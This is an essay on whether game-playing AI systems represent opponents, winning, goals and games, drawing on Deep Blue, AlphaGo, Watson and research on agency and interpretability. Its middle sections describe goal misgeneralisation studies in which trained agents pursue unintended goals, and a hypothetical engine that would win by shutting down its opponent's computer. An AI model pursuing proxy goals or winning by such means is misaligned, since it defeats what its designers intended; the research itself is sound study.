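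*Extension of the UCI protocol* (Meyer-Kahlen, 2004) describes an optional message in a standard protocol for chess programs. The message gives a program its opponent's title, rating and name, and indicates whether the opponent is a human or a computer. The example is "GM 2800 human Gary Kasparow". A program that stored this line and never used it would carry information about Kasparov without representing him. If it used only the rating, to set how strongly it avoids draws, it would represent him as a strong player. It would represent Kasparov in particular only if it connected his name with something about him, such as the openings he avoids, and chose its moves accordingly.

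Networks can now learn what such a program would need. In 2021 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained one that could identify a player among thousands with 98% accuracy from 100 of that player's games. In 2025 Zhenwei Tang and colleagues introduced Maia4All, which learns to predict an individual's moves from about 20 games, where earlier methods needed about 5,000. These networks identify or imitate people and don't choose moves to beat them. But someone could write a search that uses a model of Ann to predict her replies, instead of assuming she will play the best move. The program would then set the traps that Ann usually falls into.

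Even that program might not represent Ann as someone with a mind. It could predict that she will overlook a knight move without representing her as failing to see it, just as a chimpanzee might pass a psychologist's test by learning a rule about behaviour. Minimax comes a little closer in one respect, because it predicts a reply by working out what would best serve the opponent's goal. This is a very simple form of the intentional stance. But Deep Blue used its own evaluation function to calculate what was best for Kasparov, so the opponent in its search was in effect another Deep Blue. That opponent had all of Deep Blue's information and could never hold a false belief about the position.

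Poker programs have to allow for a difference between what the two players know. When Libratus calculated a strategy for its opponent, that strategy had to be the same whichever cards Libratus held, because the opponent could not see them. The calculation therefore represented some of what the opponent didn't know, if a player's knowledge is defined by which situations the player can tell apart. Libratus also learned to bluff this way, since a bluff can succeed only against someone who can't see the bluffer's cards. But the calculation did not include what it was like to be deceived, and it would have applied equally well if the opponent were another computer.

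## Whether a system represents that it is winning or has won

We need to distinguish between a position being favourable, a game being won, a match being won, and a victory occurring that matters to people. The fourth game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, in March 2016, shows why. AlphaGo rated its position as favourable well into the game, and then lost. It had already won the match by taking the first three games of five, but people celebrated Lee's victory that day. According to WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016), he laughed and said that nobody had ever congratulated him so much for winning one game.

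### Checks and estimates

A program can easily record that a game is over and who has won. After each move, a noughts-and-crosses program can check whether any of the eight lines contains three of the same mark, which programmers call a terminal-state check. AlphaGo's version scored a finished board and returned +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

AlphaGo mostly applied this check to simulated games, the fast playouts in its search. The check worked the same way on a simulated board as on a real one, so a result of +1 did not mean that AlphaGo had won a real game. It can't have settled any of the games in the match against Lee, because all five ended in resignation, as the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records. When Lee resigned, AlphaGo won the game, but the stones on the board did not show that he had resigned.

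Before the end of a game, a program can only estimate the result. Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's value network on complete games between human players. Consecutive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised how particular games had ended. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on self-play positions, each from a different game. The two errors were now nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234, so the network must have been responding to features of a position that go with winning.

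The quantity it learned to estimate was

v(s) ≈ E[z | s, p]

where z is the result and the policy network p chooses the moves for both sides from position *s* onwards. Since there is no value for a draw, we can convert v into a chance of winning by adding 1 and dividing by 2. A value of 0.4, for example, is a 70% chance. The estimate contains nothing about the margin of victory. A position that is certain to win by half a point has a value of 1, while one with a 90% chance of winning by fifty points has a value of only 0.8.

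Deep Blue's evaluation function also tracked whether a position was favourable, but its scores were in units like pawns. Its engineers could see from the scores which of two positions was better, but not the chance of winning from either.

### Move 78

In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move impressed the commentators. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo had made a mistake on move 79 but thought it was doing well, and did not realise its mistake until move 87. He explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he just meant the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87". AlphaGo later resigned.

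AlphaGo played black, so its moves were the odd-numbered ones. It played moves 81, 83 and 85 after its mistake and before the estimate collapsed. If the estimate was a belief about who was winning, it seems to have been false during those moves.

The estimate may have been correct just before the mistake. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review of the game using KataGo, reports that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after Lee's famous move. If so, AlphaGo correctly judged that it had a good position but then misplayed it.

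AlphaGo used the 70% to choose moves against Lee, and for that purpose the number was badly wrong. It could also be read as a fair estimate for games in which AlphaGo's own network played both sides, just as AlphaZero's value for a game against a beginner could be.

"Realised" is more misleading than "thought". A person who realises she has made a mistake compares what she now believes with what she believed before. AlphaGo's value network returned a number for each position it was given and kept no record of the number it had returned eight moves earlier. The estimate fell because the position had changed. Deep Blue came closer to realising something in this sense, because a sudden drop in its score made it search longer.

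### "AlphaGo thought it would win"

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, talked in the same way about one of the program's games, saying it was "only towards the end of the game that AlphaGo thought it would win." Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, quotes him in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) as an example of the wishful mnemonics that Drew McDermott had complained about. She takes the quotation from a 2017 article about AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie, then the world's best human player. She accepts that DeepMind's scientists know AlphaGo has no human-like thoughts or conception of a game or of winning. But she argues that such shorthand can mislead the public and the press, and can unconsciously affect how experts think about their own systems.

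We can translate Silver's sentence as "AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was high only towards the end of the game". This keeps everything he could have learned from the program, but it shows that the original was vague. Suppose the estimate was 55% after 50 moves, 65% after 150 and 95% after 250. Then AlphaGo thought it would win from early on if that means giving a win a better than even chance, but only near the end if it means being nearly sure. WGBH's *Google A.I. Clinches Series Against Humanity's Last Best Hope* (2017) quotes DeepMind's blog post about the second game against Ke Jie, which referred more carefully to "AlphaGo's estimation of the match".

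Mitchell quotes a test that McDermott proposed for such language. Instead of calling part of a program "UNDERSTAND", a programmer should call it "G0034" and see whether he can convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding. The value network does quite well on this test. If we called it G0034 and compared its outputs with the results of thousands of games, we would soon find that high outputs go with wins. We would also find that the program tends to choose moves that lead to high outputs. So it is fair to call the output an estimate of the chance of winning. We would find nothing to justify saying that AlphaGo understood what winning was or was pleased about it. Mitchell is right to object if Silver's sentence suggests either, but "AlphaGo estimated that it would probably win" is literally true.

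OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2, announced its estimated chance of winning to its human opponents in the game's chat. Levinson had wanted a program to communicate about its progress, and these messages did so in a very limited way. Such messages are good evidence that a system has an estimate. They also made OpenAI Five sound much more like a person who knows that she is winning, but a few lines of code that put a number into a ready-made sentence would be enough to produce them, so they are hardly any evidence that the system understands the sentence.

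### Resigning and agreeing to a draw

A program can use its estimate to resign. The usual method is for engineers to choose a threshold, and for the program to resign when even its best move has a lower chance of winning than that. Suppose the threshold is 10%. With a win worth +1 and a loss worth −1, a 10% chance of winning is worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8

Resigning is worth −1 because it makes the loss certain. A program that chose actions only by their expected result would therefore never resign while it had any chance of avoiding a loss.

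This supports a point Dennett made in his 2007 essay for MIT Technology Review. He wrote that the best computer chess was almost indistinguishable from the best human chess, except that computers did not know when to accept a draw. They could not be bored, embarrassed or worried about losing other players' respect. He thought offering or accepting a draw, or resigning, was the one decision in chess that involved the world outside the game, where "life is short" and other things matter more.

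A threshold makes sense only if it costs something to finish the game. If the cost is *c* and the chance of winning is *p*, playing on is worth 2p − 1 − c, and resigning is better when

p < c / 2

So a threshold of 10% treats the time saved by resigning as worth 0.2, a tenth of the difference between winning and losing. The engineers can choose this figure sensibly because they know that people get tired of watching hopeless games, but the program contains only the figure and not the reason for it. Dennett said that an arbitrary rule could simulate the decision to resign, or that the computer's handlers could make it. A resignation threshold is such a rule, so it doesn't refute him.

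His point is weaker for draws. If a program scores a draw as 0 and its own prospects as −0.2, it has a good reason to accept a draw, and that reason comes entirely from inside the game. It would need information about the outside world only in some cases, such as when a player with the better position might accept a draw because she is exhausted or because half a point is enough to win the tournament. Deep Blue's contempt setting could reflect the state of the match, but only as a number that somebody had set.

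### Watson's last bet

Watson's designers gave it both estimates of winning and a way to calculate that a win was certain. Tesauro (2011), in *Watson's wagering strategies*, describes a Game State Evaluator, which estimated Watson's chance of winning from the scores and the clues that remained. To choose a bet on a Daily Double, the program calculated

E(bet) = p·V(S + bet) + (1 − p)·V(S − bet)

for every legal bet. Here *p* is the chance that Watson would answer correctly, S is its score, and V is the estimated chance of winning with the new score.

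Tesauro and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a human contestant who had $10,400 when her opponents had $11,400 and $9,400. She bet $1,000. They estimate that this gave her a 39% chance of winning if she was right and 31% if she was wrong. Betting everything would have given her 70% and 3%. If she had a 70% chance of being right, the small bet was worth 0.7 × 39% + 0.3 × 31% = 36.6%, while betting everything was worth 49.9%. (She won anyway.)

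Watson's objective for the televised match counted second place for half as much as first. With a 0.6 chance of finishing first and a 0.3 chance of finishing second, the total was

0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75

Suppose a larger bet would have changed the chances to 0.65 and 0.1. Watson would have been more likely to win with that bet, but would have made the smaller one because the larger bet's total was only 0.70. The total was no longer an estimate of the chance of winning. Chances of 0.5 and 0.5 also give 0.75, so reading that figure as "Watson thinks it has a 75% chance" would have been wrong in both cases.

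The team debated how much second place should count and settled on half as much as a win, because finishing second would still mean beating one of the two greatest contestants in the show's history. The prizes were $1 million, $300,000 and $200,000. If the team had scored the places in proportion to the money, with 1 for first and 0 for third, second place would have counted for only one eighth. So the 0.5 came from the team's opinion of what the result would mean to people, and Watson received only the number.

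A game is *locked* when no opponent can catch the leader in the clues that remain. This usually happens before the final clue, when the leader has more than twice as much money as any opponent. If Watson has $25,000 and its opponents have $12,000 and $8,000, neither opponent can finish with more than $24,000. Watson can then bet up to $999 and win even if it answers incorrectly.

The program also protected a lock before it reached the final clue. Suppose one ordinary clue remains, worth $2,000, and the scores are $30,000 for Watson, $12,500 and $5,000. If Watson stays silent, the second player can reach at most $14,500, which doubles to $29,000 and still falls short. If Watson buzzes and is wrong, it drops to $28,000 and the second player can still win. A rule prohibited Watson from buzzing in such cases, however confident it was of the answer. At other scores, Watson could be right to buzz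 with no confidence at all. In one practice game it had $28,000, its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800, and the last ordinary clue was worth $800. A correct answer would have locked the game, and a wrong one would have left Watson no worse off than staying silent.

Before the final clue of the second game, Watson was far enough ahead to guarantee that it would win the televised match. It bet $17,973 on that clue. *Jeopardy, Day 2* (Moseman, 2011) gives the scores from the first game, and *Watson Goes Undefeated in Three Night Jeopardy Series* (HPCwire, 2011) gives those from the second.

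| | First game | Second game, before the final clue | Match total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | $35,734 | $23,440 | $41,201 if wrong |
| Jennings | $4,800 | $18,200 | $41,200 at best |
| Rutter | $10,400 | $5,600 | $21,600 at best |

Watson made the largest bet that guaranteed it would finish ahead of Jennings. In the worst case it would have finished one dollar ahead, which can hardly be a coincidence.

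HPCwire and TheWrap misunderstood this. HPCwire wrote that Watson bet as it did after "realizing that Jennings could win the game by betting high". Jennings could have won that night's game, but Watson needed to bet only $12,961 to prevent that if it answered correctly, and the match was what counted. TheWrap reported that Jennings hadn't bet enough to beat Watson, although no bet would have been enough. Both reports are good examples of what worried Mitchell. The word "realizing" sounded like an explanation but obscured what the program had calculated.

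### Did Watson know it had won?

Searle's claim that Watson did not know it had won is true if he was right that symbols in a computer mean nothing to the computer. On the other views, whether the claim is true depends on which fact we mean.

By the computer scientists' definition, Watson knew before the final clue that it could make sure of winning the match, because the scores in its memory, if accurate, guaranteed that it could. Dennett's test gives the same answer. Someone who assumed that Watson wanted to bet as much as possible, and believed the match was safe as long as it stayed ahead of $41,200, could have predicted its bet to the dollar. Assuming that it believed it was in danger would not have predicted the bet. Watson also used the calculation for more than one kind of decision, buzzing as well as betting, which makes the calculation more like a belief than a table of answers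 is.

However, all of this concerns a win that was still to come. After the final clue, Watson's strategy programs had no decisions left to make, so even if Watson stored the final scores, these programs had no use for them. Information that a system never uses is not a representation for that system. So there is a good case that Watson knew it was going to win but did not know that it *had* won. A person in the same position would have kept using the knowledge that they had won, for example to decide what to say to Jennings.

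The claim is even safer if it concerns the victory that mattered to people. Watson's calculation would have been the same if the match had been played in an empty room for no prize. IBM was to give the $1 million prize to charity, but nothing in Watson's published strategy depended on that. Jennings, by contrast, wrote under his final answer that he welcomed "our new computer overlords". To make that joke, he had to know that a computer had beaten him and that millions of viewers would see why it mattered.

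## Whether a system has a goal, and which goal

When people say that a chess program has the goal of winning, they may mean its designers' purpose, the reward that shaped it in training, the quantity it calculates when it picks a move, or the outcome its behaviour tends to bring about. We seldom need to say which, because in chess programs these four nearly always match.

Deep Blue's engineers wanted a machine that won at chess, and it did tend to win. It had almost no training reward, since the team set most of the values it used to score positions by hand. The score was in units like pawns, so it was not quite the same thing as winning. But if the engineers found that it favored positions that led to losses, they could change it to match winning more closely.

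Engineers choose the reward used to train a network, but the trained network may go straight from its input to an action without scoring any outcome. We then have to infer its goal from what it does, and several goals may fit the same behavior.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play it from the pixels on the screen. The networks received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

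The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent kept its skills in the new levels, since it still dodged the enemies, but it used them to pursue something other than the reward. The researchers distinguish the intended objective, R, from the behavioural objective, R′, which is the reward the agent appears to be maximising. In training, an agent that sought the coin would have earned the same reward on every level as one that sought the right-hand end, so the reward did not favour either objective.

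The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, so getting the coin doesn't show that it was looking for it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have, so it may have had a slight tendency to go toward the coin.

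When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to collect coins anywhere. Networks of this kind can therefore learn to seek coins, so an inability to learn this doesn't explain why the original agent ignored the coin.

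To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases in which it got that far. But the system also included a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. So the critic favoured the wall and the acting part favoured moving right, although the reward in training had been for the coin.

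The result still doesn't show whether moving right was a goal or a habit. An agent that pressed the right key whenever nothing was in the way would have behaved much the same. It would help to test the agent on a level where it has to go back left before it can reach the right-hand end.

Another of their experiments looks more like the pursuit of a goal. The agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of the keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen. It now seemed to pursue keys for their own sake, though in training they had been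 a means to the reward. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

In a third experiment, it isn't clear that the agent made a mistake. The researchers rewarded it for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" fitted the training equally well, so only the designers' intention could make one of them right.

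### A maze network with a movable target

Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese that was always in or near the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied what this network did when the cheese could be anywhere. The mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

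Researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes in which a mouse controlled by a neural network had to choose between cheese and a corner. Using three distances, they could predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for how far it had to walk. They concluded that the network had several goals and that its surroundings affected which one it pursued. We could also say that it had a single goal that gave weight to both the cheese and the corner, which would lead us to make the same predictions.

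The researchers then looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations, and 11 of the channels were active at the point that corresponded to the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from a different maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the point of choice 40% of the time if the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but only 11% of the time if it was in the same place.

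Researchers could also steer the mouse by setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse then often ignored the real cheese and went towards the place that the activation stood for. But it was hard to send the mouse to places far from its usual path to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have been tracking the cheese.

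Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but because they represent where the cheese is, they might be more like a belief than a goal. If we tricked a real mouse into thinking its cheese was in another corner, it would run there, and we would say it still wanted cheese. Karvonen's edit similarly made the chess network act as if a pawn were gone. To change the goal itself, researchers would have to make the simulated mouse head for something else while its representation of the cheese's location stayed correct.

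### Agents and devices

These experiments assume that there is a goal to find. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to test that assumption, based on Dennett's intentional stance. A device, in their sense, follows a rule that links its inputs directly to its outputs. An agent chooses whatever best serves some goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. If we start out thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

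P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many possible goals, and M_d is its probability averaged over many possible rules.

The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the calculation classed it as a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was more than 900 times as probable for an agent as for a device. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it still counted as an agent because a reactive rule explained the path even less well.

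Orseau and colleagues considered the thermostat a borderline case, because a reactive rule describes it about as briefly as a goal does. They thought there was a strong case for describing AlphaGo's policy network in terms of goals, even without its search. A mechanical description would have to list a huge number of weights, while "it wants to win" takes a few words. Butlin would disagree about the first version of that network, which only learned to predict human moves.

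Langosco and colleagues used this method to define goal misgeneralisation more precisely. Under their definition, a policy must earn little reward in the new situation while its behaviour remains more probable for an agent than for a device. In a small grid, a policy that kept going to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.0674 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

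### Would it act differently?

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues objected that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is ideally suited to stopping the water, but it isn't trying to. They proposed that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

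Their example is a mouse on ice, which we can imagine standing between two doors. It ends up at the door it aims for with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is behind the right-hand door with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it aims left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose we usually put the cheese on the left instead, so that *q* is 0.1. A mouse that has had time to learn about the change should aim left. It should also aim left if we leave the cheese alone but make the ice so slippery that *p* is 0.25. If we make both changes, it should aim right again. A mouse that adjusts in all these cases is an agent by this definition. One that always aims right is not, although it would do just as well in the original set-up.

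Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat alone as an agent, because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, and the room would get colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they count most trained networks as agents only together with their training process, because the networks generally can't adapt once training stops.

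In the CoinRun experiment, the finished network headed for the right-hand end of the level. The network together with its training process would adapt if the coins were moved, as it did when the researchers moved them during training. So the goal we attribute to the system may depend on whether we count the training process as part of it. Langosco and colleagues were interested in the finished network, which is reasonable because that is what people would use.

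The test is harder to apply to Deep Blue, because its chips had the rules of chess built in. If IBM had changed how knights moved and made new chips, the same search would have found different moves. We could say that the new chips gave Deep Blue information about the change, or that they made it a different machine. Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't settle which description is right.

### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

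MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a number instead of a yes or no. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Since a system may pursue a goal badly, they allow for every level of competence. For a single choice, the assumed probability of option *d* is

π_β(d) = exp(β·U(d)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′))

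U(d) is how well the option is expected to serve the goal, and the sum runs over all the options. When β is 0, the system chooses at random, and when β is large, it almost always picks the best option. The score is

max over β of E[log π_β(d) − log(1/n)]

where *n* is the number of options and E is the average over the choices the system really makes.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be behind either door, and the mouse can smell where it is and goes to the right place 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction sets β at log 2, or about 0.69, which gives the door with the cheese a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the mouse's score is

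0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always avoided it, because both behaviors are equally unlikely to happen by chance. A mouse that chose at random would score 0.

A working thermostat can score as high on this measure as the perfect mouse. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and warm enough the other half, and the thermostat always turns the heat on in the first case and off in the second. It scores 0.69 for the goal of keeping the room comfortable. A broken thermostat that always leaves the heat on scores 0 for that goal, but 0.69 for the goal of making the room as hot as possible.

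MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. At the extreme, any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the highest possible score if the outcomes considered are its own actions. They therefore treat the score as a measure of evidence. A low score may only mean that we have tested for the wrong goal. The score also depends on the situations we observe. In CoinRun's training levels, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level would score the same, but their scores could differ once somebody moved the coin.

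The measure also bears on whether AlphaZero's goal was winning or reward. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect one outcome only through another, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome:

score(reward) ≤ score(winning)

In AlphaZero's training, moves affected the reward only through the result of the game. Since the reward also matched the result exactly, winning and reward would score equally as possible goals. The theorem therefore allows us to say that AlphaZero's goal was to win, but it doesn't rule out that the goal was to get reward.

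### Is the answer up to us?

The proposals disagree about the thermostat:

| Proposal | What it asks | A working thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Does a goal explain the behaviour better than a reactive rule? | Borderline |
| Kenton and colleagues | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | No, unless we include its designers |
| MacDermott and colleagues | How much does assuming a goal improve our predictions? | Highest possible score |

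In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that whether something is an agent depends on where we draw the boundary between it and its surroundings, what we count as the source of its actions, which goals we treat as meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour we count as adapting. They consider these choices arbitrary. They point out, for example, that any behaviour is optimal if every outcome is worth zero. Behaviour alone therefore can't tell us what a system's goal is. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which develops Dennett's idea mathematically, also questions whether we can distinguish agents from non-agents in principle.

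Abel and colleagues are right that we have to make such choices, but "arbitrary" seems too strong. If we want to know what will happen when the weather turns cold, it makes sense to ask how the thermostat's behaviour affects the room's temperature. Given that question, the working thermostat scores 0.69 and the broken one scores 0, whatever answer we would prefer. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose between frames by how well each helps us predict and explain.

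### Planning inside a network

A planning system works out what its actions will lead to before it acts. Deep Blue clearly did this, because its engineers wrote its search algorithm. It is harder to tell whether a network can learn to plan without being given one.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for planning in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. They removed the search, so the network had to choose a move after processing the position once. Its Lichess rating was still over 2600. From 900,000 chess puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, because these were the most likely to require thinking ahead.

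In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network keeps separate activations for each square, so the researchers could test whether it used information about h4 when it chose the knight move. They altered the position slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on the altered position, and copied the activations for a single square into its processing of the original. Across all the puzzles, replacing the activations for the destination of the player's second move (h4 in this example) at the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the destination of the first move and the square where the position was altered, the most important had an average effect of only 0.55.

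Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting one number in that part to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could predict the player's later move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions, though they don't claim that it does so in all of them.

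In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that the network looks as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although the evidence gets weaker with distance. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves. Interfering with the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as we would expect if it were comparing the two. But Cruz could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and suggested testing the network on chess with slightly different rules.

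Planning doesn't always decide which move Leela makes. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the correct move but its final output was a different one. The network still showed signs of looking ahead in these puzzles. In 97.0% of them, Leela estimated a better result from the position after the correct move than from the position after the move it chose.

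Most of the correct moves in these puzzles were part of a sacrifice, and Leela's network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's later layers increasingly favoured safety. When they altered the activations to counteract this, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. These results are hard to explain by saying only that Leela wants to win. We could predict its move in these positions better by saying that it prefers to play safe, even though one of its outputs indicates that the risky move is better.

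*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports planning in a network that learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement, with no explicit model of how the game works. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. The researchers trained probes to detect concepts useful for planning, and used them to observe the network building up a plan for getting the boxes to the targets. They then altered the plans, and the network's behaviour changed as they expected.

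Mini and colleagues' edit to the maze network changed its record of where the cheese was. The Sokoban edit seems closer to changing an intention, because it changed what the network was going to do. But the new plan still served the same goal of getting boxes onto targets.

### Does a chess engine want to win?

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that a chess engine behaves as if it wants to win, and that this is what matters for predicting its moves. If we attack its queen, it will defend it or make a better move. If we block its plan, it will find another. The philosopher John Searle would deny that the engine has any motives, but he could make the same predictions.

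Critics reply that a chess engine's apparent wants cover only what happens on the board. Even when it is losing, it doesn't try to distract its opponent, find a faster computer or stop anyone from switching it off, as a person who wanted badly enough to win might.

Suppose an engineer gives a chess engine a new command that shuts down its opponent's computer and so wins the game. The engine will never use it, because its search considers only legal chess moves. If the engineer adds the command to the list of legal moves and marks it as a win, the engine will use it at the first opportunity. The engine didn't use the command before because it had no way to work out what the command would do, not because it had scruples about it.

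So both sides seem to be right about the predictions. The engine will use any means of winning that its search covers and ignore all others. The two sides still disagree about whether that is enough to count as wanting to win. We normally expect someone who wants something to notice new ways of getting it, and to weigh it against other things she wants. Kasparov wanted to beat Deep Blue, but he would presumably have left the board if the building had caught fire. A chess engine has nothing to weigh against winning, so if we say it wants to win, we are using the word for something much simpler than Kasparov's desire to win.

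## Whether a system knows that it is playing a game

Kasparov also knew that he was playing a game. Several writers have argued that nobody can play a game without knowing that it is a game. If they are right, Deep Blue was not playing chess and AlphaGo was not playing Go.

### Accepting the rules

The philosopher Bernard Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, thought that an activity is a game because of the attitude its players take to its rules. A runner wants to cross the finish line first, but she won't cut across the infield, even though that would be quicker and safe. In the rest of life, people who avoid the quickest method usually have some further reason, such as danger or expense, but the runner's only reason is that there would be no race without the rule. Suits called this the lusory attitude, from the Latin word for a game, and defined it as the "knowing acceptance" of rules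 just so that the activity they make possible can take place.

Chess fits this account less obviously than running does, because winning at chess already means winning by the rules. In the earlier paper *What Is a Game?*, Suits (1967) answered that chess players also have a simpler aim, which is to arrange the pieces so that the opponent's king is trapped. Someone could do this by sliding a knight along a diagonal, but he would not be playing chess, though he might be cheating at it. Suits also imagined a man who wants to find his own way out of a labyrinth and would turn down a lift from a friend who arrived overhead in a helicopter.

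By Suits's definition, Deep Blue was not playing chess. Its chips generated only legal moves, so it never had an illegal one to reject, such as moving a knight along a diagonal.

Liam Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* quotes a classification from Suits's later book, in which players recognise both the rules and the goal of a game, cheats only the goal, triflers only the rules, and spoilsports neither. A program that picks legal moves at random behaves like a trifler, and an engine that wins by shutting down its opponent's computer behaves like a cheat. But a human cheat knows that there is a rule and hopes nobody will notice him breaking it, whereas for the engine, shutting down the computer would be just another available move.

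Some people go further and deny that a computer follows rules at all, since illegal moves simply don't happen in it. The philosopher Alexander George (2006) was unconvinced, because human bodies also just obey the laws of nature, and because programmers intend the computer to behave as if it were following rules. He suspected that the objection rested on the intuition that human players are conscious of the rules. Suits's condition doesn't depend on that intuition, because it concerns why a player accepts the rules, and experienced players can accept them for the sake of the game while rarely thinking about them.

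### Caring and judgment

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that understanding requires caring whether one gets things right, and complained that computers "don't give a damn". According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, he was thinking first of language. To understand a story about an embarrassing evening, a reader has to know what it is to be embarrassed, and Haugeland held that only something with a self that can be hurt or diminished knows this.

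Haugeland also applied the idea to chess, which *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* describes as perhaps his paradigm of a domain that exists only because of its standards. A piece of wood is a rook because of how players treat it. Players must be able to recognise the pieces and move them as the rules require. Haugeland thought they must also be able to notice when something happens that the rules don't allow, and refuse to accept it.

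Suppose a chess player returns to the board and finds both his original bishops on white squares. This is impossible, because the bishops start on different colours and always stay on them. He will suspect that somebody has moved one, look at his record of the game and call the arbiter. An engineer could easily program a computer to detect the same impossibility and print a warning. On Haugeland's view, the computer still would not understand chess, because it would not care whether the warning was right.

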